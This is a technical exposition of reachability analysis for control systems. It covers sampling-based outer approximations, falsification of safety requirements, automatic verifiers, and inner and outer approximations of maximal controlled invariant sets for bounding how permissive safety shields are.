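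The proof covers the boundary of the initial set with D balls of radius ε/(2L). If each ball contains a sample, every boundary start is within ε/L of a simulated one, and its end point is within ε of a simulated end point. The padded hull then contains the whole boundary of R, and therefore all of R. If each ball receives a given sample with probability at least Λ, the chance that any ball remains empty after M samples is at most

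D(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

For a disc of radius 1 with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, covering the edge takes 63 balls. If we draw starts uniformly from the edge, about 690 samples reduce the chance that at least one ball contains no sample to less than 0.1%. If we instead space 32 starts evenly around the edge, every point on the edge is within 0.1 of a start, so the same Lipschitz constant guarantees that the padded hull contains R.

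Dietrich and colleagues point out that, for sampling methods in general, the information needed to turn a probabilistic guarantee into a certain one is often enough to compute a conventional outer approximation. Random samples are still convenient when it is hard to spread points evenly over the initial set. Either way, the number of points needed to cover the boundary can grow exponentially with the dimension.

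Lew and colleagues tested their method on a two-variable linear system with a small neural network controller. For L = 1 and ε = 0.02, they calculated that 1,400 samples from the boundary give an outer approximation with probability at least 99.99%. Their sampled hulls were closer than the sets from ReachLP, a formal verification method, to a reference hull of a million samples, and took much less time to compute. ReachLP's sets also became looser over longer times. The sampled hulls avoid this because each trajectory starts from the original initial set. But ReachLP's containment guarantee is certain and doesn't require the user to supply a Lipschitz constant.

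Adversarial sampling can reduce the number of samples needed, but in Liu and colleagues' tests on a simulated robot arm, the number still grew quickly with the dimension. Their theoretical lower bound doesn't apply to adversarial sampling, because its samples depend on each other.

### Checking learned reachable tubes

Sampling can also test a neural network that approximates a value function. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) draw random states from a set that such a network classifies as safe and simulate the network's control from each one. A trajectory that avoids the unsafe states shows that a safe control exists from its starting state. A trajectory that reaches them doesn't show that no safe control exists, because another control might have succeeded.

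This reasoning works because their systems have no disturbance. With a disturbance, a successful simulation would show only that one disturbance signal is harmless. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

One of their systems has three cars that must avoid each other, with nine state variables in total. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states failed. The formula for a fixed set then implies, with 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Their earlier method could certify a set only if no sample failed. By accepting some failures, they enlarged the set for the three cars by 45%, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974% (with δ = 10⁻¹⁶). The unsafe states are rare under the sampling distribution, but real cars might enter them much more often.

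To improve the sets, Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, giving more weight to errors that make states look safer than they are. With a guaranteed safe share of 99.99%, retraining enlarged the safe set by 2.3% for the cars and by 9.6% for a rocket that has to land in a target zone. When they added no-go zones to the rocket problem, only the retrained network yielded a set at that level.

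Lin and Bansal also derive their bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts a set's boundary to achieve a chosen coverage. It scores each sample, for example by its distance outside the set, and sorts the scores. With 999 samples and a 99% target, the boundary moves to the 990th lowest score. A new sample's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so the sample has at least a 99% chance of falling within the new boundary. This chance is an average over all possible draws of the 999 samples, and a particular draw may give lower coverage. For the bound on the failure probability to hold for a particular draw with 99.9% confidence, it must rise from 1% to about 2.3%.

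*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) identifies a mistake in that derivation. Conformal prediction requires the user to choose the target coverage in advance, but Lin and Bansal calculate it from the number of failures they observe. Allowing for every possible number of failures fixes the mistake but weakens the guarantee. In tests on the Duffing oscillator with 1,500 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, the corrected conformal bound averaged 2.8%, compared with 2.26% for the test of a fixed set. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.84% and 0.73%.

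Lin and Bansal's bound is still valid, because it is the same as the formula for a fixed set, but the set must be fixed before the test. If we test many sets on the same samples and keep the largest one that passes, the chances of a misleading result add up. With δ = 10⁻¹⁶, this makes little difference, since even 1,000 attempts raise the total chance to at most 10⁻¹³.

### Combining sampled inner sets with statistical outer sets

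If R is convex and the conditions for padding hold, the sampled hull and the padded hull give a two-sided estimate of R, with a Hausdorff distance of exactly ε between them. The inner side is certain apart from numerical error, and the outer side holds with confidence 1 − δ. The estimate is useful for a system available only as a simulator, provided its Lipschitz constant is known. It can also help diagnose a verifier. If the verifier's outer approximation extends far beyond the padded hull, the verifier probably causes most of the excess, and refining its computation may be worthwhile.

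The gap inequality requires an outer set that certainly contains R, so the estimate isn't a certificate. With a set that has only been tested for coverage, the gap can be badly misleading. In the example with 20 random disturbances, the sampled hull [−8, 8] and the tested set [−10, 10] are only 2 apart, but some reachable states lie as far as 10 outside the tested set. Minkowski sums give the certified outer approximation [−20, 20]. This set is exact, but it extends 12 beyond the sampled hull on each side. Two more simulations, one with every disturbance equal to 1 and one with every disturbance equal to −1, extend the hull to [−20, 20] and reduce the gap to zero.

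## Proving that unsafe or goal states can be reached

An inner approximation that contains an unsafe state proves a violation, but to correct the system, an engineer also needs to know which initial state and inputs lead there. Many linear methods provide this information in the coefficients of the computed set.

### From an unsafe state to a trajectory

In the room example, write the initial temperature difference as 6 + 2α₀ and the effect of the weather in the first and second hours as α₁ and α₂, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. After two hours, the difference is

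x₂ = 1.5 + 0.5α₀ + 0.5α₁ + α₂.

Suppose a rule forbids differences above 3 degrees after two hours. A linear program can search for coefficients that break the rule, such as 0.8 for all three. The difference then starts at 7.6 degrees and, with the weather adding 0.8 degrees each hour, falls to 4.6 degrees after one hour and 3.1 after two. Simulating this trajectory confirms the violation without relying on the set computation.

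Goyal, Bergman and Duggirala (2023) use the same principle for discrete-time linear systems in *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems*. Each step adds one coefficient per input, so a system with five state variables and two inputs has 205 coefficients after 100 steps, and the linear program is still small.

This works only if every coefficient represents part of the start or an input. In an outer approximation, some coefficients represent errors, so a state in the set may be unreachable. Wetzlinger and colleagues shrink an outer approximation to obtain an inner one. The result contains only reachable states, but its coefficients still include the error terms, so finding a trajectory requires a separate search. Serry and Liu suggest solving an optimal control problem to find the control when a start can be steered into a target.

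Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, recover starts for nonlinear systems from an outer approximation. They use polynomial zonotopes, which keep track of where each trajectory started. In one example, an oscillator with two variables has to satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6.4. At time 1, their published set gives

x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.77 + 0.05α₁ + 0.66α₂ − 0.22α₁² − 0.2α₁α₂ + e,

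where α₁ and α₂ describe the start and the error e lies between −0.59 and 0.59. Without the error, the largest value is about 6.46, for a start near (−1.07, 1.2). With the error, this start could lead to any value between 5.87 and 7.05, so only a simulation can confirm that it breaks the rule. If the limit were 5.5 instead, the set could prove some violations by itself. For α₁ = 0 and any α₂ above 0.49, even the lowest possible value exceeds 5.5.

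Finding a violating trajectory this way took 0.12 seconds, compared with an average of 0.38 seconds for the simulation-based tool S-TaLiRo. For a quadrotor with 12 variables, the times were 0.13 and 10.4 seconds. However, the shorter times cover only the search for a starting state, which requires an already computed reachable set.

### Attaining a goal

If an inner approximation covers the goal, every goal state can be reached from some start, though perhaps not from every start. Suppose w is now the heating and cooling system, and the goal after one hour is a difference of 1.5 to 2.5 degrees. The reachable set [1, 5] covers the goal. But a room that starts with a difference of 8 degrees can't get below 3, so it misses the goal whatever the controller does.

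If the goal is 2 to 3 degrees, the controller can reach it from every initial temperature, because the backward set 2([2, 3] ⊕ [−1, 1]) = [2, 8] contains them all. The controller still has to choose the right input, since full heating from 8 degrees leaves the room at 5. Some trajectories miss the goal, so no outer approximation of the reachable set can fit inside it.

For a linear system with convex initial and input sets, we can prove that a whole goal is reachable by finding one trajectory to each of its corners, because weighted averages of these trajectories reach every state in between. In the room, starting at 4 with w = −1 leads to 1 degree, and starting at 8 with w = 1 leads to 5. To reach 2.5 degrees, we give the first trajectory a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8. The average start is then 5.5 and the average input is −0.25, which together lead to 2.5. A rectangular goal in the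 plane requires four such trajectories, and the number doubles with each additional dimension.

### When one simulation is enough

If the only question is whether a system can violate a safety requirement, one simulated trajectory that violates it is enough, provided that the numerical error is too small to change the result. Such a simulation can take much less computation than an inner approximation. A counterexample of this kind led the organisers of a verification competition to relax the speed limit in a spacecraft benchmark from 0.05 to 0.055 metres per second.

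The hard part is finding the trajectory. If we draw the start and the weather uniformly at random, only about one simulation in 12,000 exceeds 3.4 degrees after two hours. A linear program finds the worst case, 3.5 degrees, directly. Tools such as S-TaLiRo use better search methods than random sampling, but failing to find a violation usually doesn't prove that none exists. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) describes algorithms for discrete-time systems that explore the state space at increasingly fine resolution until they find a violation or can guarantee that none exists for a restricted class of inputs. If they find none, they also provide an inner approximation of the reachable set.

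Inner approximations can also identify whole regions of starting states that lead to a violation. Suppose again that w is the weather, and that the limit after one hour is 2.5 degrees. For every start between 4 and 8 degrees, the room exceeds the limit in some weather, and for every start above 7 it does so in all weather, because even the most favourable weather leaves it above 2.5. A single simulated violation from 7.5 degrees wouldn't show whether different weather could have prevented it.

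Wetzlinger and Althoff compute backward reachable sets within seconds for linear systems with a control, a disturbance and well over 100 state variables. We can prove that every initial state in such a set leads to an unsafe state only if the set is an inner approximation and the order of the quantifiers over controls and disturbances matches the claim.

Goyal and colleagues argue that one counterexample may give a designer little insight, because violations can differ in when and how often they occur. Their method finds the combinations of time steps at which a single trajectory can be unsafe. It writes the conditions for being unsafe at each step in terms of the same coefficients, then checks which conditions can hold together. Suppose the limits in the room are 4 degrees after one hour and 3 after two. Each limit can be broken, but a room at 4 degrees or less after one hour can't exceed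 3 an hour later. So every trajectory that breaks the second limit has already broken the first, and a controller that enforces the first enforces both.

The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Goyal and colleagues store them in a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on whether the trajectory is unsafe at each step. Merging equivalent nodes made their diagrams up to 67% smaller.

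### A loop that proves or refutes

Wetzlinger and colleagues combine inner and outer approximations in an automatic verifier for linear systems. The user provides the system, the safe and unsafe sets, and the time horizon, but no settings for the algorithm.

1. Estimate a suitable error limit ε from a few simulations.
2. Compute an outer approximation O within ε of the reachable set, and shrink it to get an inner approximation I.
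3. If O lies inside every safe set and misses every unsafe set, report that the system is safe.
4. If I leaves a safe set or meets an unsafe set, report a violation.
5. Otherwise, reduce ε and return to step 2.

The verifier computes the new ε from the distance between I and the unsafe states and the size of the overlap between O and the unsafe states. It keeps the new value between 10% and 90% of the old one, so that ε always shrinks but not too abruptly. The table shows how this could work for the room after one hour, when the true set is [1, 5] and the limit is 4.9.

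| Round | ε | Outer approximation | Inner approximation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | [0.8, 5.2] | [1.3, 4.7] | Undecided |
| 2 | 0.2 | [0.95, 5.05] | [1.15, 4.85] | Undecided |
| 3 | 0.05 | [0.98, 5.02] | [1.03, 4.97] | Violation |

A verifier with only the outer approximation could keep refining it without ever proving that the violation is real. A strict refutation should use the inner approximation at a single time, when the reachable set is convex.

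Wetzlinger and colleagues tested the verifier on benchmarks from the ARCH competition, an annual comparison of verification tools. The last two columns give the competition times for JuliaReach and for CORA with settings chosen by experts.

| System | Variables | Inputs | Result | Rounds | Seconds | CORA, expert settings | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 125 | 0 | Safe | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.13 |
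| Heat flow | 1,000 | 0 | Safe | 1 | 59 | 9.3 | 32 |
| Clamped beam | 200 | 1 | Safe | 2 | 144 | 30 | 12 |
| Hospital building | 48 | 1 | Safe | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.012 |
| Space station | 273 | 0 | Safe | 1 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Space station | 273 | 0 | Violation | 4 | 10 | 0.072 | 1.4 |
| Space station | 270 | 3 | Safe | 2 | 75 | 59 | 10 |
| Space station | 270 | 3 | Violation | 3 | 191 | 38 | 10 |

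The automatic verifier reached the right verdict every time. It was much slower than the other tools on the two violations, but those tools only showed that they couldn't prove safety. That was enough for the competition because the organisers already knew that these systems were unsafe. For a new system, failure to prove safety could mean that the outer approximation was too loose.

The verifier also proved in 64 seconds that an autonomous car could safely follow a planned path through traffic. The road boundary consisted of 460 polytopes, and the six other vehicles added 170 unsafe sets that changed over time. The verifier could not have proved a plan unsafe, because the inner approximation is always empty for this model. For such systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues recommend simulation-based search.

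### Refutation in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition for linear systems had two participants, CORA and JuliaReach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes random benchmarks that their developers could not see in advance. The generator places unsafe sets at the border of an outer approximation to create a safe benchmark, and attaches them to an inner approximation to create a violation. A looser approximation makes the benchmark easier, because it leaves more room between the unsafe sets and the border of the true reachable set.

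CORA took 0.4 to 46 seconds on each of the six random benchmarks, which had between 10 and 5,000 variables. It used a fully automated verifier, probably the one by Wetzlinger and colleagues, for systems with up to 1,000 variables. JuliaReach halved its time step whenever the result was inconclusive, and stopped once the step fell below 10⁻⁵. It handled the systems with 10 and 50 variables in 0.18 and 15 seconds, but crashed on the one with 100. The published times don't show how much harder refutation was, because the results don't identify which benchmarks had violations.

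Refutation is less developed for systems that switch between modes. The competition includes two versions of a spacecraft docking manoeuvre in which the spacecraft may abort too late. The report describes them only as "presumably unsafe", and tools are asked to use the same settings as for the safe versions.

### When the reachable set only touches the unsafe states

The verifier's loop needs some margin to prove that a system is safe or unsafe. If the reachable set stays at least a distance δ from the unsafe states, the loop proves safety once ε is below δ. If some unsafe state lies at least δ inside the reachable set, the loop finds the violation once ε is at most δ.

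The loop can run forever if the reachable set only touches the unsafe states. Suppose a rule forbids differences of 5 degrees or more after one hour. The room can reach exactly 5, so it can break the rule. Every outer approximation contains 5, but the inner approximation generally stops just short of it, however small ε becomes. If the rule instead permits 5 degrees but nothing higher, the room is safe, but the outer approximation generally extends slightly past 5. Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that computing the outer approximation takes finitely many steps for any positive ε, but this doesn't guarantee that the whole loop ends.

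A simulation can settle the first case, because a start of 8 degrees and the warmest weather lead to exactly 5. In general, rounding errors make such an exact result hard to confirm, so a practical solution is to accept a small tolerance. With ε = 0.0005, the loop can prove that the room stays below 5.001 degrees and that it can exceed 4.999. The competition's heat-flow benchmark has a similar two-sided goal, which is to find a maximum temperature that the system can reach, such that a temperature about 10⁻⁴ higher is unreachable.

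### Certificates that a target is unreachable

To prove that a particular target is unreachable, it isn't necessary to enclose the whole reachable set. Hasenohr, Pouchol and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted proofs of non-reachability for linear finite-dimensional control systems*, look for a single direction p that separates the reachable set R from a closed, convex target Y at time T. They define

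J(p) = max over x ∈ R of p·x − min over y ∈ Y of p·y.

If J(p) is negative, all of R lies on one side of a plane and all of Y on the other. If the permitted controls form a closed and bounded set, a direction p with negative J(p) exists exactly when no permitted control reaches Y at time T.

The method can calculate how far R extends in direction p without computing R. It follows p backward in time through a related linear equation, then adds up the greatest effect a permitted control can have at each moment. For example, if x′ = u starts at 0 with u between −1 and 1, the reachable set at time 1 extends to 1 in the positive direction. For a target of 1.2, J(1) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which proves that the target and every state less than 0.2 away from it are unreachable.

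A computer obtains only an approximate value of J(p), so Hasenohr and colleagues add explicit bounds on the errors from dividing time into steps and from rounding. If the sum is still negative, p is a rigorous certificate that anyone can check independently. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the target is reachable, because the search may have missed the right direction or the error bounds may be too wide. If the target only touches the reachable set, no certificate exists. In the example, J(1) is zero for a target of exactly 1, and the control u = 1 reaches it.

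## Bounding how permissive a shield could be

A shield replaces a controller's action when that action could lead to a safety violation. An overly cautious shield also replaces harmless actions. Inner and outer approximations can bound how many of its interventions are unnecessary, but they must approximate the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, rather than the reachable set.

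### The largest set a shield can protect

Suppose a discrete-time system moves from state x to f(x, u) when the controller picks u from U, and let X be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints. The *one-step predecessor* of a set S contains the states in X from which some control leads into S:

Pre(S) = { x ∈ X : f(x, u) ∈ S for some u ∈ U }.

A set S within X is *controlled invariant* if S ⊆ Pre(S). This means that from every state in S, some control keeps the system in S for the next step, and so the system can stay in S forever. Any union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because each state can use a control that works in one of the original sets. The union of all controlled invariant sets within X is the maximal controlled invariant set, S∗. If there is a disturbance, the chosen control must keep the system in the set for every value the disturbance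 can take.

For example, let xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, with u between −1 and 1, and require x to stay between −2 and 2. From x = 1, the control u = −1 leads back to 1. From x = 1.1, even the best control, u = −1 at every step, leads to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6, which breaks the constraint. S∗ is therefore [−1, 1], half as wide as X.

Any shield that guarantees safety for ever keeps the model inside S∗. The set of states that the shielded system can visit is controlled invariant, because every state in it satisfies the constraints and the shield permits at least one action there, which leads to a state in the same set. The set therefore lies inside S∗.

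*Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) states that a controller that always satisfies the constraints can only use controls that keep the next state in S∗ under every disturbance. The most permissive shield allows all of these controls. *Exploiting Structure in Safety Control* (Liu, 2024) describes a supervisor that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one. The supervisor works with any controlled invariant set, but a smaller set permits fewer actions.

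A shield that checks only a few steps ahead can allow more. In the example, a shield that rules out violations within the next two steps can accept x = 1.25, because the state can move to 1.5 and then 2. No control can prevent a violation on the third step.

### Which blocked actions had to be blocked

Suppose we know sets A and B with A ⊆ S∗ ⊆ B, where A is controlled invariant, and a shield permits an action exactly when the next state lies in A. Our conclusions about a blocked action depend on the state it would have led to.

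- If the next state lies outside B, it also lies outside S∗, so every shield with a permanent guarantee has to block the action.
- If the next state lies in B but not in A, the case is undetermined. The state may lie in S∗, in which case a better shield could permit the action, or it may not.

When the system is subject to disturbances, the shield had to block an action if at least one disturbance could lead outside B. If every disturbance leads into B but at least one leads outside A, it is undetermined whether the shield had to block the action.

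Suppose a controller proposes 10,000 actions and the shield blocks 300, of which 210 could have led outside B. Then at most 90 of the blocks were unnecessary. To prove that some were unnecessary, we need another controlled invariant set, A′, perhaps computed by a slower method. The union of A and A′ is also controlled invariant, so a shield based on it could have permitted any blocked action that leads into A′ under every disturbance.

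A shield needs an inner approximation of S∗ that is itself controlled invariant. If we add a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2 to the earlier example, S∗ becomes [−0.8, 0.8]. The interval [−0.1, 0.1] lies inside S∗, but from any state in this interval, the disturbance can push the system out of the interval whatever the control, so a shield based on it would have no action to permit. The outer set B doesn't have to be controlled invariant, because we only use it to prove that some actions are unsafe.

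### A braking example

A car drives towards a barrier at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so at this speed S∗ contains all distances of at least 10 metres. A cautious shield requires at least 12 metres, and an outer approximation excludes only distances below 9.5 metres.

The shield's safety margin is therefore at most 12 − 9.5 = 2.5 metres larger than necessary. The true surplus is 2 metres, but the two approximations alone don't rule out 2.5. If a second inner approximation showed that 10.8 metres is enough, the surplus would be at least 1.2 metres.

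Suppose the controller makes a decision every 0.4 seconds and proposes to coast, which brings the car 4 metres closer at the same speed.

| Distance before coasting | Distance after | Shield's decision | What the two sets prove | Is coasting safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 m | 12.5 m | Permits | Coasting is safe | Yes |
| 14.5 m | 10.5 m | Blocks | Nothing | Yes |
| 13.8 m | 9.8 m | Blocks | Nothing | No |
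| 13 m | 9 m | Blocks | The shield had to block it | No |

### Iterating inward and outward

The standard way to approximate S∗ from outside is to start with R₀ = X and repeatedly compute Rₖ₊₁ = Pre(Rₖ). Rₖ contains the states from which the system can satisfy the constraints for k more steps. Every Rₖ contains S∗, so stopping at any k gives an outer approximation. If two successive sets are equal, they equal S∗.

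To approximate S∗ from inside, we can start with a small controlled invariant set and apply the same operation. Each new set contains the previous one and is also controlled invariant, so a shield can use it even if the iteration stops early. For xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, we can start with the single state 0, since u = 0 keeps the system there.

| Steps | Half-width, inward from X | Half-width, outward from {0} |
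|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1.001 | 0.999 |

Neither iteration ever reaches [−1, 1] exactly. Rungger and Tabuada note that the inward sets converge to S∗ in Hausdorff distance if the constraint sets are closed and bounded, but that these sets are generally not controlled invariant, so they don't yield a safe controller. For the same reason, *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) adds a separate algorithm for inner approximations.

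Rungger and Tabuada offer two remedies for linear systems. The first allows a small violation of the constraints. Once Rₖ extends at most ε beyond Rₖ₊ₙ, where n is the number of state variables, they enlarge the later sets slightly. The result contains S∗ and is controlled invariant if the states and controls may exceed their limits by δ = cε. They compute the constant c in advance using linear programs. In one example, the state constraint requires one variable to be at least 26. The inward iteration raises this minimum to 26.33, then 26.44, and so on towards 26.5. With k = 3, the permitted violation is δ = 8/243, or about 0.03.

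The second remedy produces an inner approximation. It iterates inward but keeps a state only if some control leads into Rₖ with a margin of at least ρ. It stops when Rₖ extends at most ρ beyond Rₖ₊₁. At that point, Rₖ₊₁ is controlled invariant if it is convex, because any state at least ρ inside Rₖ lies in Rₖ₊₁.

Rungger and Tabuada's 2016 paper also states this result for non-convex sets, where it can fail. Take xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ again, with X = [−1, 1], ρ = 0.2 and only two possible controls, −1 and 1. After one step, the method keeps [−0.9, −0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. No point of X is more than 0.2 away from these intervals, so the method stops. But the state 0.5 can only move to 0 or 2, and neither lies in the result. Checking whether the final set lies inside its own predecessor would reveal the error.

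Liu analyses how fast the outward iteration converges for linear systems with convex, closed and bounded constraint and disturbance sets. If the starting set is also convex, closed and bounded, and lies in the interior of one of the later sets, the Hausdorff distance between the iterates and S∗ shrinks exponentially. For polytopes, a linear program can check this condition.

The unheated room shows what can happen without it. Suppose the temperature difference must stay between −5 and 5 degrees and the weather adds or removes up to one degree. The whole interval [−5, 5] is invariant, but the outward iteration from [−2, 2] never grows, because a room that starts outside [−2, 2] can still be outside it an hour later. If we start from [−2.1, 2.1] instead, the half-width grows to 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.6 and then 5.

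In Liu's two-variable example, the iteration reached S∗ after 16 steps. The theorem guarantees exponential convergence but doesn't give the rate, and Liu leaves finding it without computing all the sets to future work. We therefore also need an outer approximation to bound how far an unfinished outward iteration is from S∗.

This is a problem for large systems. Liu also describes a faster inner method, which considers only control sequences that eventually repeat. The conditions for safety then form a finite list of inequalities in the initial state and the controls. The method took less than 3 seconds for systems with 200 state variables and no disturbance, and less than 5 seconds for systems with 20 variables and a disturbance. According to Liu, the best methods that compute the sets explicitly in discrete time can barely handle more than five variables. For larger systems, the only available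 outer approximation may be the constraint set X itself, which can leave most blocked actions undetermined.

### Pavings of the maximal set

For nonlinear systems, pavings can provide both approximations, as they do for other backward sets. In *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016) work in continuous time, where S∗ is called the viability kernel. They first look for functions V such that, wherever V(x) = 0, some control makes V decrease. If the set where V(x) ≤ 0 also satisfies the constraints, the system can stay in it forever.

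The algorithm then extends these sets box by box. It adds a box to the inner approximation if some control takes the whole box into that approximation without violating a constraint on the way. It excludes a box if every control leads from it into states that violate the constraints or are already excluded. It halves the remaining boxes and repeats both tests.

They tested the method on a car with an engine that is weak compared with gravity. The car must stay on a hilly track and keep its speed within limits. Finding the initial sets, which are ellipses around the tops and bottoms of the hills, took 10 seconds. The paving then took 1 hour and 23 minutes at a precision of 0.1. Slides by Mullier, Chapoutot and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2016), *Towards a viability kernel computation in higher dimensions with interval analysis*, describe the method as unsuitable for more than two state variables.

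*Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) studies discrete-time systems in which the control enters linearly. Its algorithm repeatedly shrinks a set made of boxes, keeping a box only if it can find a single control that takes the whole box into the current set. The algorithm always stops after finitely many steps. The final set is controlled invariant and contains every set that is controlled invariant with a margin r, meaning that from each state in such a set, some control leads to a state at least r inside it. Using smaller boxes reduces r.

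*Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) points out that a margin can absorb disturbances, modelling errors and computational errors. But even a small margin can exclude much of S∗ if the control is weak. For xₖ₊₁ = 1.01xₖ + uₖ, with u between −0.01 and 0.01 and x between −2 and 2, S∗ is [−1, 1]. Requiring a margin of 0.005 halves the width of this interval, and requiring a margin of 0.01 leaves no states.

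Brown and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier interval method that tests only a finite number of controls. The system was an inverted pendulum on a cart, and the table gives the size of each controlled invariant set as a share of the permitted region.

| Method | Share of the permitted region | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 97.9% | 0.54 |
| Earlier method, 10 controls | 59.8% | 0.12 |
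| Earlier method, 1,000 controls | 97.9% | 0.59 |

The permitted region is an outer approximation of S∗, so Brown and colleagues' set can miss at most 2.1% of the region. Their set also shows that S∗ covers at least 97.9% of the region, so the smaller set that the earlier method produced with ten controls misses between 38.1% and 40.2% of the region. A shield that used the smaller set would be far more cautious than necessary, but one could not have known this from the smaller set alone.

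### When a neural network models the system

In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider systems whose next state is the sum of a conventional model and a neural network. The control can be any value in a box U, so the maximal controlled invariant set S∗ depends on the system and not on a particular controller. The paper covers the permitted states with boxes and sorts these into boxes that together form a controlled invariant set, boxes outside S∗, and undetermined boxes.

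For each box of states, the algorithm needs a control that takes the whole box into the current candidate set. It first computes upper and lower bounds on the next state that are linear in the control u. These bounds form a box that moves and changes size as u changes. The box can start or stop fitting inside the candidate set only when one of its sides crosses an edge of the candidate set's boxes. These crossings divide the infinite set U of controls into finitely many regions, and testing one control from each is enough.

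For example, suppose the next state lies between 0.8 + u and 1 + u for every state in a box, with u between −1 and 1, and the candidate set is [−1, 1]. These bounds cross an edge of the candidate set only at u = 0 and u = 0.2 within the permitted range, so the algorithm can test one control from each resulting interval, such as −0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. It finds that −0.5 works for every state in the box, because the next state then lies in [0.3, 0.5].

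The algorithm halves boxes that fail the test, discards those that still fail at the smallest permitted size, and repeats this until the candidate set stops changing. Only the final set is sure to be controlled invariant. A separate algorithm finds boxes outside S∗ by checking that every control leads to a violation or to an already excluded box. This second algorithm can stop early, because later steps never reverse an exclusion.

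Ye and colleagues tested two systems, each with two state variables. The first is a small ReLU network trained to imitate a car keeping to its lane. Computing the inner set took 0.22 to 3.81 seconds, depending on the steering range and the box size. The second is a moving agent in a turbulent flow, which a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons approximates. The agent's own speed is limited, so a strong current can carry it out of the permitted area.

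| Smallest boxes per axis | Seconds for the inner set |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 79.5 |
| 2,048 | 245.1 |
| 4,096 | 2,056.3 |

Each refinement halves the width of the smallest boxes, so four times as many would fit in the permitted area. The last refinement increased the running time more than eightfold, even though the algorithm tests boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. The running times don't include the search for boxes outside S∗.

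In Ye and colleagues' figures, the undetermined region shrinks as the boxes get smaller. The paper doesn't report the region's volume, which is an upper bound on how much of S∗ the inner set misses, so we can't tell how much permissiveness the eightfold increase in time added. Ye and colleagues leave to future work both measuring approximation errors and handling systems with disturbances.

### From the size of the set to the performance of the task

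A larger controlled invariant set never forces a shield to block more actions. The effect on the task is harder to predict, but the two approximations can bound it. Let J(S) be the best score a controller can achieve on a task of fixed length while keeping the system in S. Every controller that stays in A also stays in S∗, and every controller that stays in S∗ also stays in B, so

J(A) ≤ J(S∗) ≤ J(B).

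The shield based on A therefore reduces the best possible score by at most J(B) − J(A). This bound compares the best controller for each set. A particular controller may lose more if it responds badly to the shield's interventions, or it may gain from them.

In the braking example, suppose the car has to reach the barrier and stop there as quickly as possible without exceeding 10 metres per second, and that the required braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The shield makes the car brake steadily over the last 12 metres, which takes 2.4 seconds. Without the surplus distance, the car could drive the first 2 of those metres at full speed and brake over the remaining 10, which would take 2.2 seconds in total. The outer approximation proves only that the car needs at least 2.15 seconds. The shield therefore adds at most 0.25 seconds per stop, and the actual delay is 0.2 seconds.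 On a ten-minute trip with 20 stops, the total delay is less than 1% of the travel time, even though the shield requires 20% more braking distance than necessary.

A gentle driver who always starts braking 25 metres before the barrier would lose no time, because this driver never visits the states that the shield unnecessarily forbids. Those states still count towards the difference in volume between A and S∗.

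Conversely, a small missing region can make a task impossible. Suppose a round robot 0.6 metres wide has to move between two rooms, each 5 metres square, through a doorway 0.9 metres wide in a thin wall. The robot can stop instantly, so S∗ contains every position in which it doesn't touch a wall. An inner set that contains both rooms but not the doorway misses less than 1% of those positions, but a robot restricted to that set can never reach the other room.

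Counting interventions while the system performs its task gives more weight to the states that matter, but the count applies only to the shield used. With a more permissive shield, the controller would visit other states and might trigger more or fewer interventions there. A controller that learns from experience may also change its behaviour. To compare shields directly, one can run the same task with different sets. Liu does this by simulating a lane-keeping supervisor with the maximal set and with smaller inner sets.

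Even a shield based on exactly S∗ can be too cautious if its disturbance set includes disturbances that never occur. In the example with a disturbance of up to 0.2, S∗ is [−0.8, 0.8]. If the real disturbance never exceeds 0.1, the system could safely use [−0.9, 0.9]. Better approximations of [−0.8, 0.8] can't recover the extra states.

Information about the disturbance can help too. In Liu's four-state example, two states are safe, but the right action in one of them depends on the next disturbance. That state is therefore outside S∗ unless the controller knows the disturbance in advance. Sensors that provide this information, such as a camera that detects a bend in the road, may make a shield more permissive than a closer approximation would.

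Liu also proposes a controller for states outside S∗, where no permanent guarantee is possible. It chooses controls that can withstand the largest range of disturbances. In the four-state example, two of the three actions keep the system safe under one of the two disturbances, while the third always leads to a violation. A shield that rejects every action outside S∗ can't distinguish between these three actions.

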